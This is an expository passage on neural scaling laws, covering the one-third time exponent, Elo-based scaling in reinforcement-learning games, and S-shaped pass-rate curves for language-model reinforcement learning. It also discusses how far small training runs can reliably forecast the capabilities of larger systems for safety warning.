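*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponent for training time to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Usually only a few tokens could plausibly come next, so the model has to produce sharply peaked probabilities, which requires widely spread scores. Once the spread, s, is large, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s, so the slope that drives training is proportional to 1/s². Since s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², s³ grows at a constant rate, so s increases as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Here τ is training time, which is roughly proportional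 to the amount of data when a model sees each text once. The argument requires peaked probabilities but no power law in the data. When the group gave a toy model flat probabilities to learn, its loss fell almost exponentially.

They thought the bottleneck was the softmax at the model's output, and suggested that a design that doesn't predict over the whole vocabulary might avoid it. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore instead place the bottleneck in attention, the part of a transformer that picks out relevant earlier tokens and has its own softmax functions. When they trained a small model to copy another model's raw scores, without using the output softmax, the one-third law still appeared. A new paradigm that changed only the output would therefore probably keep the old exponent.

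The exponent for width comes from overlap between the features a network represents. Width, m, is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token at each layer. A language model has far more than m features to represent, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two such directions is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built a toy model and varied how strongly it was pushed to overlap features. When they discouraged overlap, the model represented only the most frequent features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skills example. When they encouraged overlap, the loss fell as about 1/m for several kinds of frequency distribution, provided they weren't too skewed. Four families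 of real language models had a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

A model's depth, ℓ, is its number of layers. If most layers make similar small corrections, their independent errors partly cancel, as they do when repeated measurements are averaged, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/ℓ. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports this pattern in real language models but could not rule out other causes.

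Liu and Gore add the three terms to the usual floor:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

The number of parameters N is proportional to m²ℓ, so for a well-proportioned model the last two terms before the floor combine into one proportional to N^(−1/3). If compute C is then split well between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−1/6), so it falls by 32% with each tenfold increase in compute.

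They tested the formula on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, on runs reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study, and on a third family, Farseer. Most of their fits hold the exponents fixed, which makes agreement easier. The table gives the values from fits that let the exponents vary.

| Runs | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
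|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | model size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The evidence for the one-third law in time and data is good. But the width exponent is about two standard errors from its predicted value, and Farseer's exponent for model size is more than three standard errors away. The Pythia results are weak evidence about width and depth, because Liu and Gore fitted three constants to only six models. They also left out the least-trained runs, 80 of 404 for Farseer, reasoning that the theory describes only late training.

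Liu and Gore define a universality class by its exponents, and they expect mixture-of-experts and looped models to belong to the same class with different coefficients. The joint mixture-of-experts law in the previous section does not fit this view neatly, because its exponents depend on the number of experts. The learner-based work also comes largely from one group of collaborators, and Jeff Gore of MIT is an author of every paper. Another group has derived the one-third exponent more rigorously for a single softmax, but did not test it on language models.

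### Telling the two families apart

If the data determine the exponent, a new paradigm that learns from the same text should improve with scale at about the same rate, provided it can exploit long-range correlations. If the learner determines it, a system without attention or superposition could have different exponents, or no power law at all. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute with a compute exponent of 1/6, but only 8 times as much with an exponent of 1/3. A forecaster who assumed 1/6 when the true exponent was 1/3 would badly overestimate how much more compute a small system needed to become dangerous.

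The refitted laws in the previous section do not show which family of explanations is right. Diffusion language models had about the same compute exponent as autoregressive ones, but they use the same architecture and learn from the same kind of text, so either family can explain the similarity. A matching exponent is also not enough to tell the families apart, because the skills example gives D^(−1/3) from the data alone and the softmax argument gives the same exponent.

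Changing the data while keeping the learner is more informative. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a randomly linked network of about 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 0.75 in data and 1.03 in model size. This is strong evidence that a scaling law does not need a power law in the data. It does not show that softmax is the cause, though, because even estimating a table of probabilities by simple counting gives an error inversely proportional to the amount of data.

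They then moved closer to real language, first with text generated from word-pair statistics and then with text from small transformers. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the data affect at least one exponent, contrary to the simplest version of the learner-based view. However, these networks were very small, and Liu and Gore claim fixed exponents only for large, well-trained ones.

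*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with softmax attention to networks with linear attention, which has no softmax, on the same data. The networks saw a list of inputs with numerical labels and had to predict the label of a new input by averaging the labels of the two most similar ones. The loss stopped improving after one or two layers with linear attention, but with softmax attention it kept falling, roughly as 1/ℓ above a floor, where ℓ is the number of layers. This held however unevenly the variation in the data was spread. On an easier task, which required copying a single label, the linear network's loss did follow a power law in depth, with an exponent that depended on the data.

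This experiment is the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison, but its design favored the result. Each layer of the softmax network read the same examples, and the output averaged the layers' predictions, so some 1/ℓ improvement was to be expected. The linear network's layers could update the examples as well as read them, so softmax was not the only difference. The group saw similar signs in more realistic networks, but the experiment covers only depth.

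A cleaner test would be to train a transformer and a learner without any softmax on the same text, well into late training, and fit the floor for each. Equal exponents would suggest that the data determines the exponent, and different exponents would suggest that the learner does. The reverse test would be to train one kind of transformer on TinyStories and WikiText and see whether the exponents are 0.185 and 0.141, respectively, or one third for both. Fitting the floor matters because Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out can reduce an exponent by more than half, and an error of that size could explain the whole disagreement for TinyStories. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore make this objection to Cagnetta and colleagues' analysis.

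Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are fairly flat and the data determine the exponent. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the one-third law applies. This could mislead forecasters, because small, briefly trained systems might show only the early, slower rate. Over a thousandfold increase in data, an exponent of 0.16 leaves a third of the reducible loss, while an exponent of one third leaves a tenth. A forecast based on the small runs would then underestimate the large system's performance, even if those runs formed a smooth curve.

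### Systems that neither theory covers

Both theories describe a network that gradually reduces its loss on data whose statistics stay the same. They do not apply to a program that searches through candidate solutions, because they do not relate the number of candidates to the chance of finding a good one. They also do not apply to an agent that learns from reward, because it produces its own data, and the frequency of each situation changes as it improves. In some games, such an agent's performance does not rise steadily with scale. If a brain-like system went on learning from its surroundings, its data would also shift.

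A law might still exist in these cases, and researchers could look for one without knowing its cause, as Kaplan and colleagues did for language models. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) offers a purely empirical formula that allows for bends and reversals. It extrapolated considerably better than simpler formulas across a varied set of tasks. But a more flexible formula needs more runs to fit, as happened with mixture-of-experts models. Lavie and colleagues caution that even the familiar power-law form may be partly an artefact of fitting overly restrictive formulas.

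## Reinforcement learning and the choice of measure and curve

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives numerical rewards for some of its actions. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Because there is usually no loss to extrapolate, the obvious measure of success is the return, the total reward in one episode of play, averaged over many episodes. A forecaster predicting such a system's performance from small runs has to choose what to measure and which curve to fit, and a poor choice of either can ruin the forecast.

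### Why the average score need not rise smoothly

An agent's return depends on how the game's designer awards points. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game built for testing agents, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The average return could therefore rise slowly at first and then quickly, even if the agent's skill improved steadily. A forecaster who extended the early part of the curve would then underestimate later returns. If the final bonus were 100 points, the curve would bend more sharply, although the levels would be no harder to finish. A language model's loss avoids this problem because it is calculated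 from probabilities, not from a designer's scoring rules.

### Ratings from matches between agents

For two-player games, researchers borrowed the Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players. If player i has a rating of r_i and player j a rating of r_j, the expected score of i against j, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. One can also give each player a strength γ, so that player i's expected score against player j is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). The two descriptions agree if a player's Elo rating is r = 400·log10(γ). If Elo then rises log-linearly, by c points with each tenfold increase in compute C, strength follows a power law, proportional to C^(c/400). Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, observe that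 researchers sometimes overlooked power laws because they had plotted Elo.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns entirely by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves, and then had 2,800 saved versions of the networks play one another. On every board, the best Elo for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Where Elo was rising, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time.

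The curves from small boards predicted those for larger boards, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. This suggests that forecasters could extrapolate from easier versions of a task, and not only from smaller models. The flat stretch at the start of the curves is less encouraging, because the compute an agent needed to beat random play increased fourfold with each step in board size, or about 4,000 times from the smallest board to the largest. Somebody who tested only small runs on the largest board would have seen no progress.

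Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. In both, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. In Connect Four, strength kept following its trend with network size until agents were within ten Elo points of a perfect player. Jones's results for Hex imply a much larger exponent, about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. The procedure worked for all three games, but a forecaster who used the Connect Four exponent for Hex would have greatly underestimated the gains from more compute.

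AlphaZero's network has a loss, because it learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will choose. Neumann and Gros measured this loss on positions that a game-solving program had evaluated, and found that the loss predicted playing strength poorly. So even where a reinforcement learner has a loss, it may not be the right measure to extrapolate. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can instead use Elo to work out in advance the best network size for their compute budget.

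Elo has limits too. Only differences between ratings matter, so an Elo of 1,000 means nothing until somebody fixes the zero point. Elo ratings also assume that if one agent usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this fails and the ratings are useless. Most tasks that people want AI to do also have no opponent.

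### Compute as the measure of performance

Hilton and colleagues avoided the uneven score by measuring performance in compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same return. Suppose that training an agent to average 15 points in StarPilot takes at least 10^16 FLOP. Any agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^16 FLOP, even if its own training used ten times that. For models of the optimal size for their training compute, intrinsic performance equals that compute by definition, so the curve no longer has the bends seen in the raw score.

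What remained was to find how performance depends on the size of the model and the amount of experience. In slightly altered lettering, their law is

I^(−β) = (N_0/N)^a + (S_0/S)^b

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, S is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment, and the other letters are constants. It has the same form as the law of Kaplan and colleagues for language models, with I^(−β) in place of the loss. It fitted three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, once Hilton and colleagues left out the beginning of training.

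The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the values for language models. The coefficients varied far more. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits task to be a good use of compute. Part of the reason may be that rewards in some tasks come long after the actions that earned them. When the group artificially lengthened this delay in the digits task, the amount of experience needed grew roughly in proportion. Even the exponents are uncertain, because the group used snapshots from within each run to save on cost and tuning, as Kaplan and colleagues had.

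Intrinsic performance is useful for deciding how large a model to train, but it cannot be used to warn of danger in advance. Finding the score that corresponds to an intrinsic performance of 10^20 FLOP requires training a model with 10^20 FLOP and measuring its score. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extrapolate to unseen levels of performance unless the task has another measure that improves smoothly.

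They found such a measure in two of their environments. In Dota 2 it was a rating similar to Elo, though the fit was worse for the strongest agents. In CoinRun, where an agent either reaches a coin or fails, it was the ratio of failures to successes. This ratio fell as compute to the power −0.40 on easy levels and −0.48 on hard ones, so ten times the compute cut it by about 60% and 67% respectively. Both measures are based on odds, since Elo is a logarithm of the odds of beating an opponent and the CoinRun ratio is the odds of failing a level.

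### An Elo rating for single-player games

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way to use Elo in games without an opponent. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a much harder game in which the agent gathers equipment, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. They then ran simulated tournaments in which every agent played the same 1,024 reserved versions of a game. In each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They calculated Elo ratings from the win rates between all pairs and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

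The scoring rules now matter much less. An agent gets one win whether it beats its rival by 1 point or by 100, so a large bonus at the end of a level cannot cause a jump in the curve by its size alone.

Zheng and colleagues first looked for the best settings. At each of several small budgets, they tried 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and model size, and fitted power laws to the combinations that did best. With settings chosen by those laws, they then trained models of many sizes at five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, as in the isoFLOP profiles of Hoffmann and colleagues. Reinforcement learning is noisy, so they repeated each run with ten random seeds, which took 320 runs for StarPilot and 460 for Craftax. The best ratings at each budget gave them two log-linear laws:

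StarPilot: Elo = 241·log10(C) − 3186

Craftax: Elo = 224·log10(C) − 1987

They tested these at 10 and 100 times the largest compute used in the fit.

| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1151.5 | 1110.7 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1392.5 | 1312.3 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2043.0 | 2087.5 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2266.8 | 2185.9 |

The predictions for 10^19 FLOP were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent as strong as predicted would beat the actual one about 61% of the time. The agents trained on 10^19 FLOP were as good as the laws had predicted for a little under half that compute. This is a good result for an extrapolation ratio of 100, and a developer watching for danger would have erred on the side of caution.

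However, the Craftax figures may show the line starting to bend. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP the rating rose by only 98 points, less than half the 224 that the law predicts. Part of the shortfall arises because the two ratings were obtained differently. At 10^18 FLOP the group trained models of many sizes and took the best rating from the fitted curve, but at 10^19 FLOP they had enough compute for only one configuration per game, the one their laws predicted to be best. At 10^18 FLOP the size predicted to be best was rated only 25 points below the actual best in Craftax, so this difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

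In the same experiment, the choice of measure strongly affected how predictable scaling looked. The group also fitted log-linear laws to the same agents' average scores. In StarPilot the score law fitted the small runs well but extrapolated much worse than the Elo law, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. Someone who plotted only the score might have concluded that Craftax agents do not scale predictably.

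As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, an Elo rating describes how an agent compares with others in the tournament, not what it can do. Their largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, against 20.6% for the best previously published, but the Elo law alone could not have predicted that percentage. A forecaster would also need a curve from rating to score, and that curve would have all the unevenness that Elo had removed. The same problem would arise in forecasting a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. The ratings also depend on having agents of many different strengths. A gap of 2,186 points implies odds of about 300,000 to 1, which 1,024 games are too few to measure, so agents of intermediate strength have to link the strongest agent to the random one.

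### The reversal in Craftax

Larger compute budgets normally call for larger models, but Zheng and colleagues found a range of budgets in Craftax where this did not hold. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

They think the cause is a rule of the game. On most levels, the agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is already open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Agents learn to fight first because fighting is easier. Later they discover that going through the door earns more, and they stop fighting while they learn to do that, although fighting would still earn rewards. An agent that is replacing one skill with another doesn't need a bigger network to hold both, so the smaller model has the advantage because it can play more of the game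 for the same compute. The measured success rates fit this account. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP, the agents began to enter the dungeon and defeated fewer enemies. Other researchers had already described how one source of reward can suppress learning from another, which they called ray interference.

Zheng and colleagues left the runs at 10^14 FLOP out of their Craftax fits. They could tell these runs were anomalous because they also had results from much larger ones. A group working on a new paradigm whose largest budget was 3 × 10^14 FLOP would have seen the best model size shrink as compute grew, and could not have known that the trend would reverse.

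They argue from this that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. Whether a law holds would depend on how the environment's rules interact with its rewards, and perhaps on the algorithm, since they tested only one. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the reversal affected the best model size, while the performance of the best agents still followed the Elo law closely enough at higher budgets for the law to be useful. But Craftax has fixed rules and a fixed set of rewards, and an agent working in the outside world would face many more situations where learning one skill displaces another.

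### An S-shaped curve for language models

Reinforcement learning is now also a standard stage in training language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. Unlike Elo, it has an upper limit of 1, so a log-linear law must eventually fail. The curve also depends on the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from.

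Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a saturating law, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. R_max is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Far beyond C_mid, the formula approaches an ordinary power law, in which the gap to R_max shrinks as C^(−B).

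The group spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the project (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). In the largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and its prediction closely matched the rest of the run. They measured pass rates on 1,000 problems set aside for the purpose, with 16 answers to each.

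A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. When the fit started at 5,000 hours instead, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from either starting point, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

This is strong evidence for the S-shape over the power law, but the test of extrapolation was easier than the size of the run suggests. The forecast extended only by a factor of two, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. With the fitted constants for this run (B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would make 98% by 100,000. A developer who wants early warning would need to predict the ceiling from runs well short of the midpoint, which would be much harder.

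Methods also differ in where they level off, and a method that leads early may end lower. The table gives constants that Khatri and colleagues fitted to four versions of their recipe, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Version | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling | Share of gain made by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 70% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 12% |
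| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 15% |
| Larger, mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 48% |

A laboratory that compared the standard version and the longer-answer version at 4,000 GPU-hours would probably drop the longer-answer version, although it has the higher ceiling. The difference in ceilings, 0.035, exceeds the 0.02 error margin the group estimated from three repeated runs. Caballero and colleagues consider such changes of lead common. Fitted curves can reveal them in advance, as with the invented pair of paradigms, but here only if the early points are enough to determine the ceiling.

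The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In an early version, calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding errors had lowered the first estimate, so a forecaster who took 0.52 as the limit of the whole approach would have been wrong. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

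Some recipes never reached a predictable plateau. A widely used one, modelled on DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. More and more of its answers ran past the length limit and were cut off. Khatri and colleagues claim only that stable recipes are predictable, and a small run may not last long enough to show whether a recipe is stable.

### Two laws that fit the same points

An October 2026 comparison makes the saturating law less certain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model in two ways, on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus some programming problems. They fitted both the saturating law and a log-linear law to the first 200 training steps. On average scores, both laws had an R² (the share of the variation in the points that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. On single tests, R² was between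 0.845 and 0.987, and neither law was clearly better.

Both runs then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run that included programming levelled off, so the saturating law predicted it better and the log-linear law increasingly overshot. The two runs used the same model, training method and mathematics problems, but adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics changed which curve gave the better forecast. A forecaster could not have told which curve to trust from how well each had fitted the earlier data.

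Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had mainly tested on problems from the same collection they trained on, while Cheng and colleagues included separate tests of programming and planning. Scores on these tests were noisier and the forecasts more brittle. In some cases the data points hardly determined the fitted constants. For the run on mathematics alone, the saturating law gave a programming ceiling of 1.0, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other run, the ceiling on the same programming test was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. The model had already scored 0.367 at step 200, so the fit based on training steps left almost no room for improvement, while the fit based on GPU-hours left a lot.

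Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both curves fit. In their simplified model, the network first picks a strategy for solving a problem and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that work. They prove that both laws approximate the resulting gains over a limited stretch of training, with an error that shrinks as the square of the stretch's width. Either law should therefore fit closely over a short range, so a close fit there is weak evidence for what happens beyond it.

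In an invented example, a saturating law has a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 0.8, B = 0.5 and a midpoint of 100 units of compute. A log-linear law that adds 0.208 for every tenfold increase in compute can match it exactly at three points.

| Compute | Saturating law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

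With runs at 10, 100 and 1,000 units, a forecaster could not choose between the two laws. The last log-linear figure is impossible for a pass rate, so the log-linear law must fail at some point, but the figure does not show where. Doubling the compute, as both groups did in their main tests, would not be enough to choose between the laws either. At 2,000 units they predict 0.65 and 0.67, a difference no larger than the error margin that Khatri and colleagues found for their ceilings.

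Suppose that a system becomes dangerous at a score of 0.75. Reaching that score takes about 4,800 units of compute under the log-linear law and 22,500 under the saturating law. If the dangerous score is 0.81, reaching it takes about 9,400 units under the log-linear law, while no amount of compute is enough under the saturating law. A more flexible formula, such as the one Caballero and colleagues propose, could take either shape, but these three points would not determine which.

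The choice of curve is partly a choice of measure. The saturating law can be rearranged as

(R − R_0)/(R_max − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come, which is again a kind of odds. This ratio follows a power law in compute, as playing strength does in Hex and Connect Four, so its logarithm rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as Elo does. Apart from the ceiling, the S-shaped curve for language models and the straight Elo line for games are the same law applied to different measures.

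The ceiling matters most for safety, and its meaning varies. In Connect Four it is perfect play, which no agent can improve on. On a mathematics test, the score may level off because the remaining problems have wrong answer keys, because the training recipe is flawed, or because the model has learned all it can from the training problems. Only the last is a limit on the model's abilities, and even that might disappear with new training problems. A developer who saw a score flatten at 0.8 would need to know which explanation was right before treating a larger run as safe.

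## How far ahead a small run can see

A developer who wants warning of danger from a new paradigm has to predict a score at a scale much larger than the small runs, then work out what a system with that score could do. Researchers have made much more progress on predicting scores than abilities.

### Extrapolations that researchers have checked

OpenAI made some of the longest extrapolations on record for GPT-4, its 2023 language model. It predicted the model's final loss from runs with 10,000 times less compute, and the model's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with 1,000 times less. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note that the coding forecast was for an average over many problems, and that individual problems did not always follow the smooth trend. In *Rethinking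 Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) accepts the forecasts as accurate but says it is unclear which techniques and conditions made them possible. Other developers therefore can't count on matching these forecasts.

The best recent case is Delphi, a series of open language models from the Marin project. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and were within 0.2%. Registering the forecast in advance meant they could not choose the formula after seeing the result, as Zholus and colleagues did for their robot world model. Marin also registered a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model trained on 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252, and the finished model's loss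 was lower. A lower loss than forecast is good for the developer, but in a forecast of danger, an error in this direction means that the system is more capable than expected.

Xiao's own forecasts were less successful. For each of two training recipes, Xiao fitted the usual power law with a floor to five runs of up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Results diverged from the predicted curve at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP for one recipe and about 10^21 for the other, so neither forecast held up to 30 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

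The table lists these cases alongside cases from other paradigms. It also includes a forecast from *Hinted Scaling Laws* of how well the largest Delphi model would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Forecast | Quantity | Extrapolation ratio | What grew | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | loss | 10,000 | model | described as accurate |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval pass rate | 1,000 | model | described as accurate |
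| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | GSM8K accuracy | 1,000 | model | under 3 points |
| Delphi | loss | 300 | model | 0.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo in two games | 100 | model | about 80 points too high |
| von Rütte and colleagues | diffusion model's loss | 50 | model | close to the line |
| Xiao | loss, two recipes | under 10 and under 30 | model | left the predicted curve |
| Krajewski and colleagues | accuracy on 12 tests | up to 6.7 | model | 2.0 points on average |
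| Zholus and colleagues | robot world model's loss | about 4 | model | under 1% |
| Khatri and colleagues | mathematics pass rate | 2 to 3 | length of run | close match |
| Cheng and colleagues | mathematics pass rate | nearly 2 | length of run | varied with the training problems |

All the ratios above 100 come from language models that predict the next token, a paradigm whose recipes many laboratories have refined for years. The highest ratios elsewhere are 100 for game-playing agents and 50 for diffusion. If a ratio of 100 were also possible in a new paradigm, a laboratory worried about systems at 10^26 FLOP would need good runs at 10^24 FLOP, which is more compute than DeepMind used for Gopher and probably more than an early research group could afford.

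A small error in the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the small runs. Suppose the fitted line is right at the largest small run but its exponent is 10% too low. If the forecast puts some level of performance at R times the compute of that run, the system will reach it with less compute than forecast, by a factor of R^0.1. That factor is about 1.6 when R is 100, 2 when R is 1,000 and 4 when R is a million.

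The range of the small runs also affects how accurate a forecast is. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest runs from a fit. Removing all runs above 2 × 10^20 FLOP makes the predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP worse, and if readers remove more runs, the fit fails.

### Longer runs and larger models

The last two studies in the table, both on reinforcement learning for language models, predicted how a single model would perform if its training continued. This is easier than predicting how a larger model would perform, because the network, its settings and its training problems stay the same, and the forecaster only has to extend one curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) made the same kind of prediction over a longer range, using a model's first 80,000 training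 steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute.

A larger model can fail in ways that no smaller one did. Xiao trained a series of language models of increasing width with the same learning rate. The loss fell smoothly until about 10^20 FLOP, where a model with a width of 3,072 had a higher loss than the trend predicted because its training had become unstable. An extra normalisation step inside the attention layers fixed the problem, but nothing in the smaller runs had shown that it would be needed.

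Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model. They predicted its performance by fitting a new curve to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000, rather than by using the smaller model's results. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and a forecast based only on the smaller model's curve would have put the ceiling too low. The group leaves laws that cover model size to future work, so for this kind of training nobody has yet shown that results from small models can be used to predict the performance of large ones.

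### Crossovers between methods

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures to look for crossovers like the one in the invented example, where the method that is worse at small scale becomes better at larger scale. They trained over 100 models, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, on the same text and then fine-tuned them on language tests. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale but was not the best at every size. One rival, the Evolved Transformer, was designed by an automated search. The table shows both architectures' scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

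| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A group that stopped at the second size would have picked the wrong architecture. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, scaled much worse than the transformer. Its pretraining score improved by 2.7% from the base to the large size, compared with 8.4% for the transformer.

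Some of these differences may reflect how well researchers at the time knew how to scale each design. The largest mixture-of-experts model in the study did worse than the next largest, and Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled it badly.

Xiao extended the curves for the two recipes whose forecasts failed, to predict where they would cross. One recipe, which normalised the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the parameters) and made a few other changes, did better in small tests. The extended curves crossed between 4 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but the other recipe actually overtook it between 2 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, at less than a thirteenth of the predicted compute. Xiao could not explain why the first recipe lost its advantage.

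Small tests rank methods well in some mature settings. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to Meta's recommendation models on reduced versions that needed 79 to 88% less compute. For one model, six of the 14 changes had effects larger than the random variation between runs, and the small versions ranked all six correctly. But the reduction was only five- to eightfold, and the paper recommends some full-scale checks for newer architectures, where nobody has verified that small versions behave like large ones.

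Forecasting a new paradigm is also difficult because its recipe may change every few months. In the invented example from the start, the new paradigm's reducible loss was 3·(C/10^18)^(−0.08). Suppose a better recipe raises the exponent from 0.08 to 0.10. At 10^20 FLOP, this has the same effect as using 3.2 times as much compute with the old recipe, which the laboratory would notice. At 10^24 FLOP, it has the same effect as using 32 times as much. The old forecast would then be far too reassuring about large systems, and the laboratory would have to repeat its small runs with the new recipe to correct it. Real improvements can be larger, as with the reinforcement-learning recipe that more than doubled the slope.

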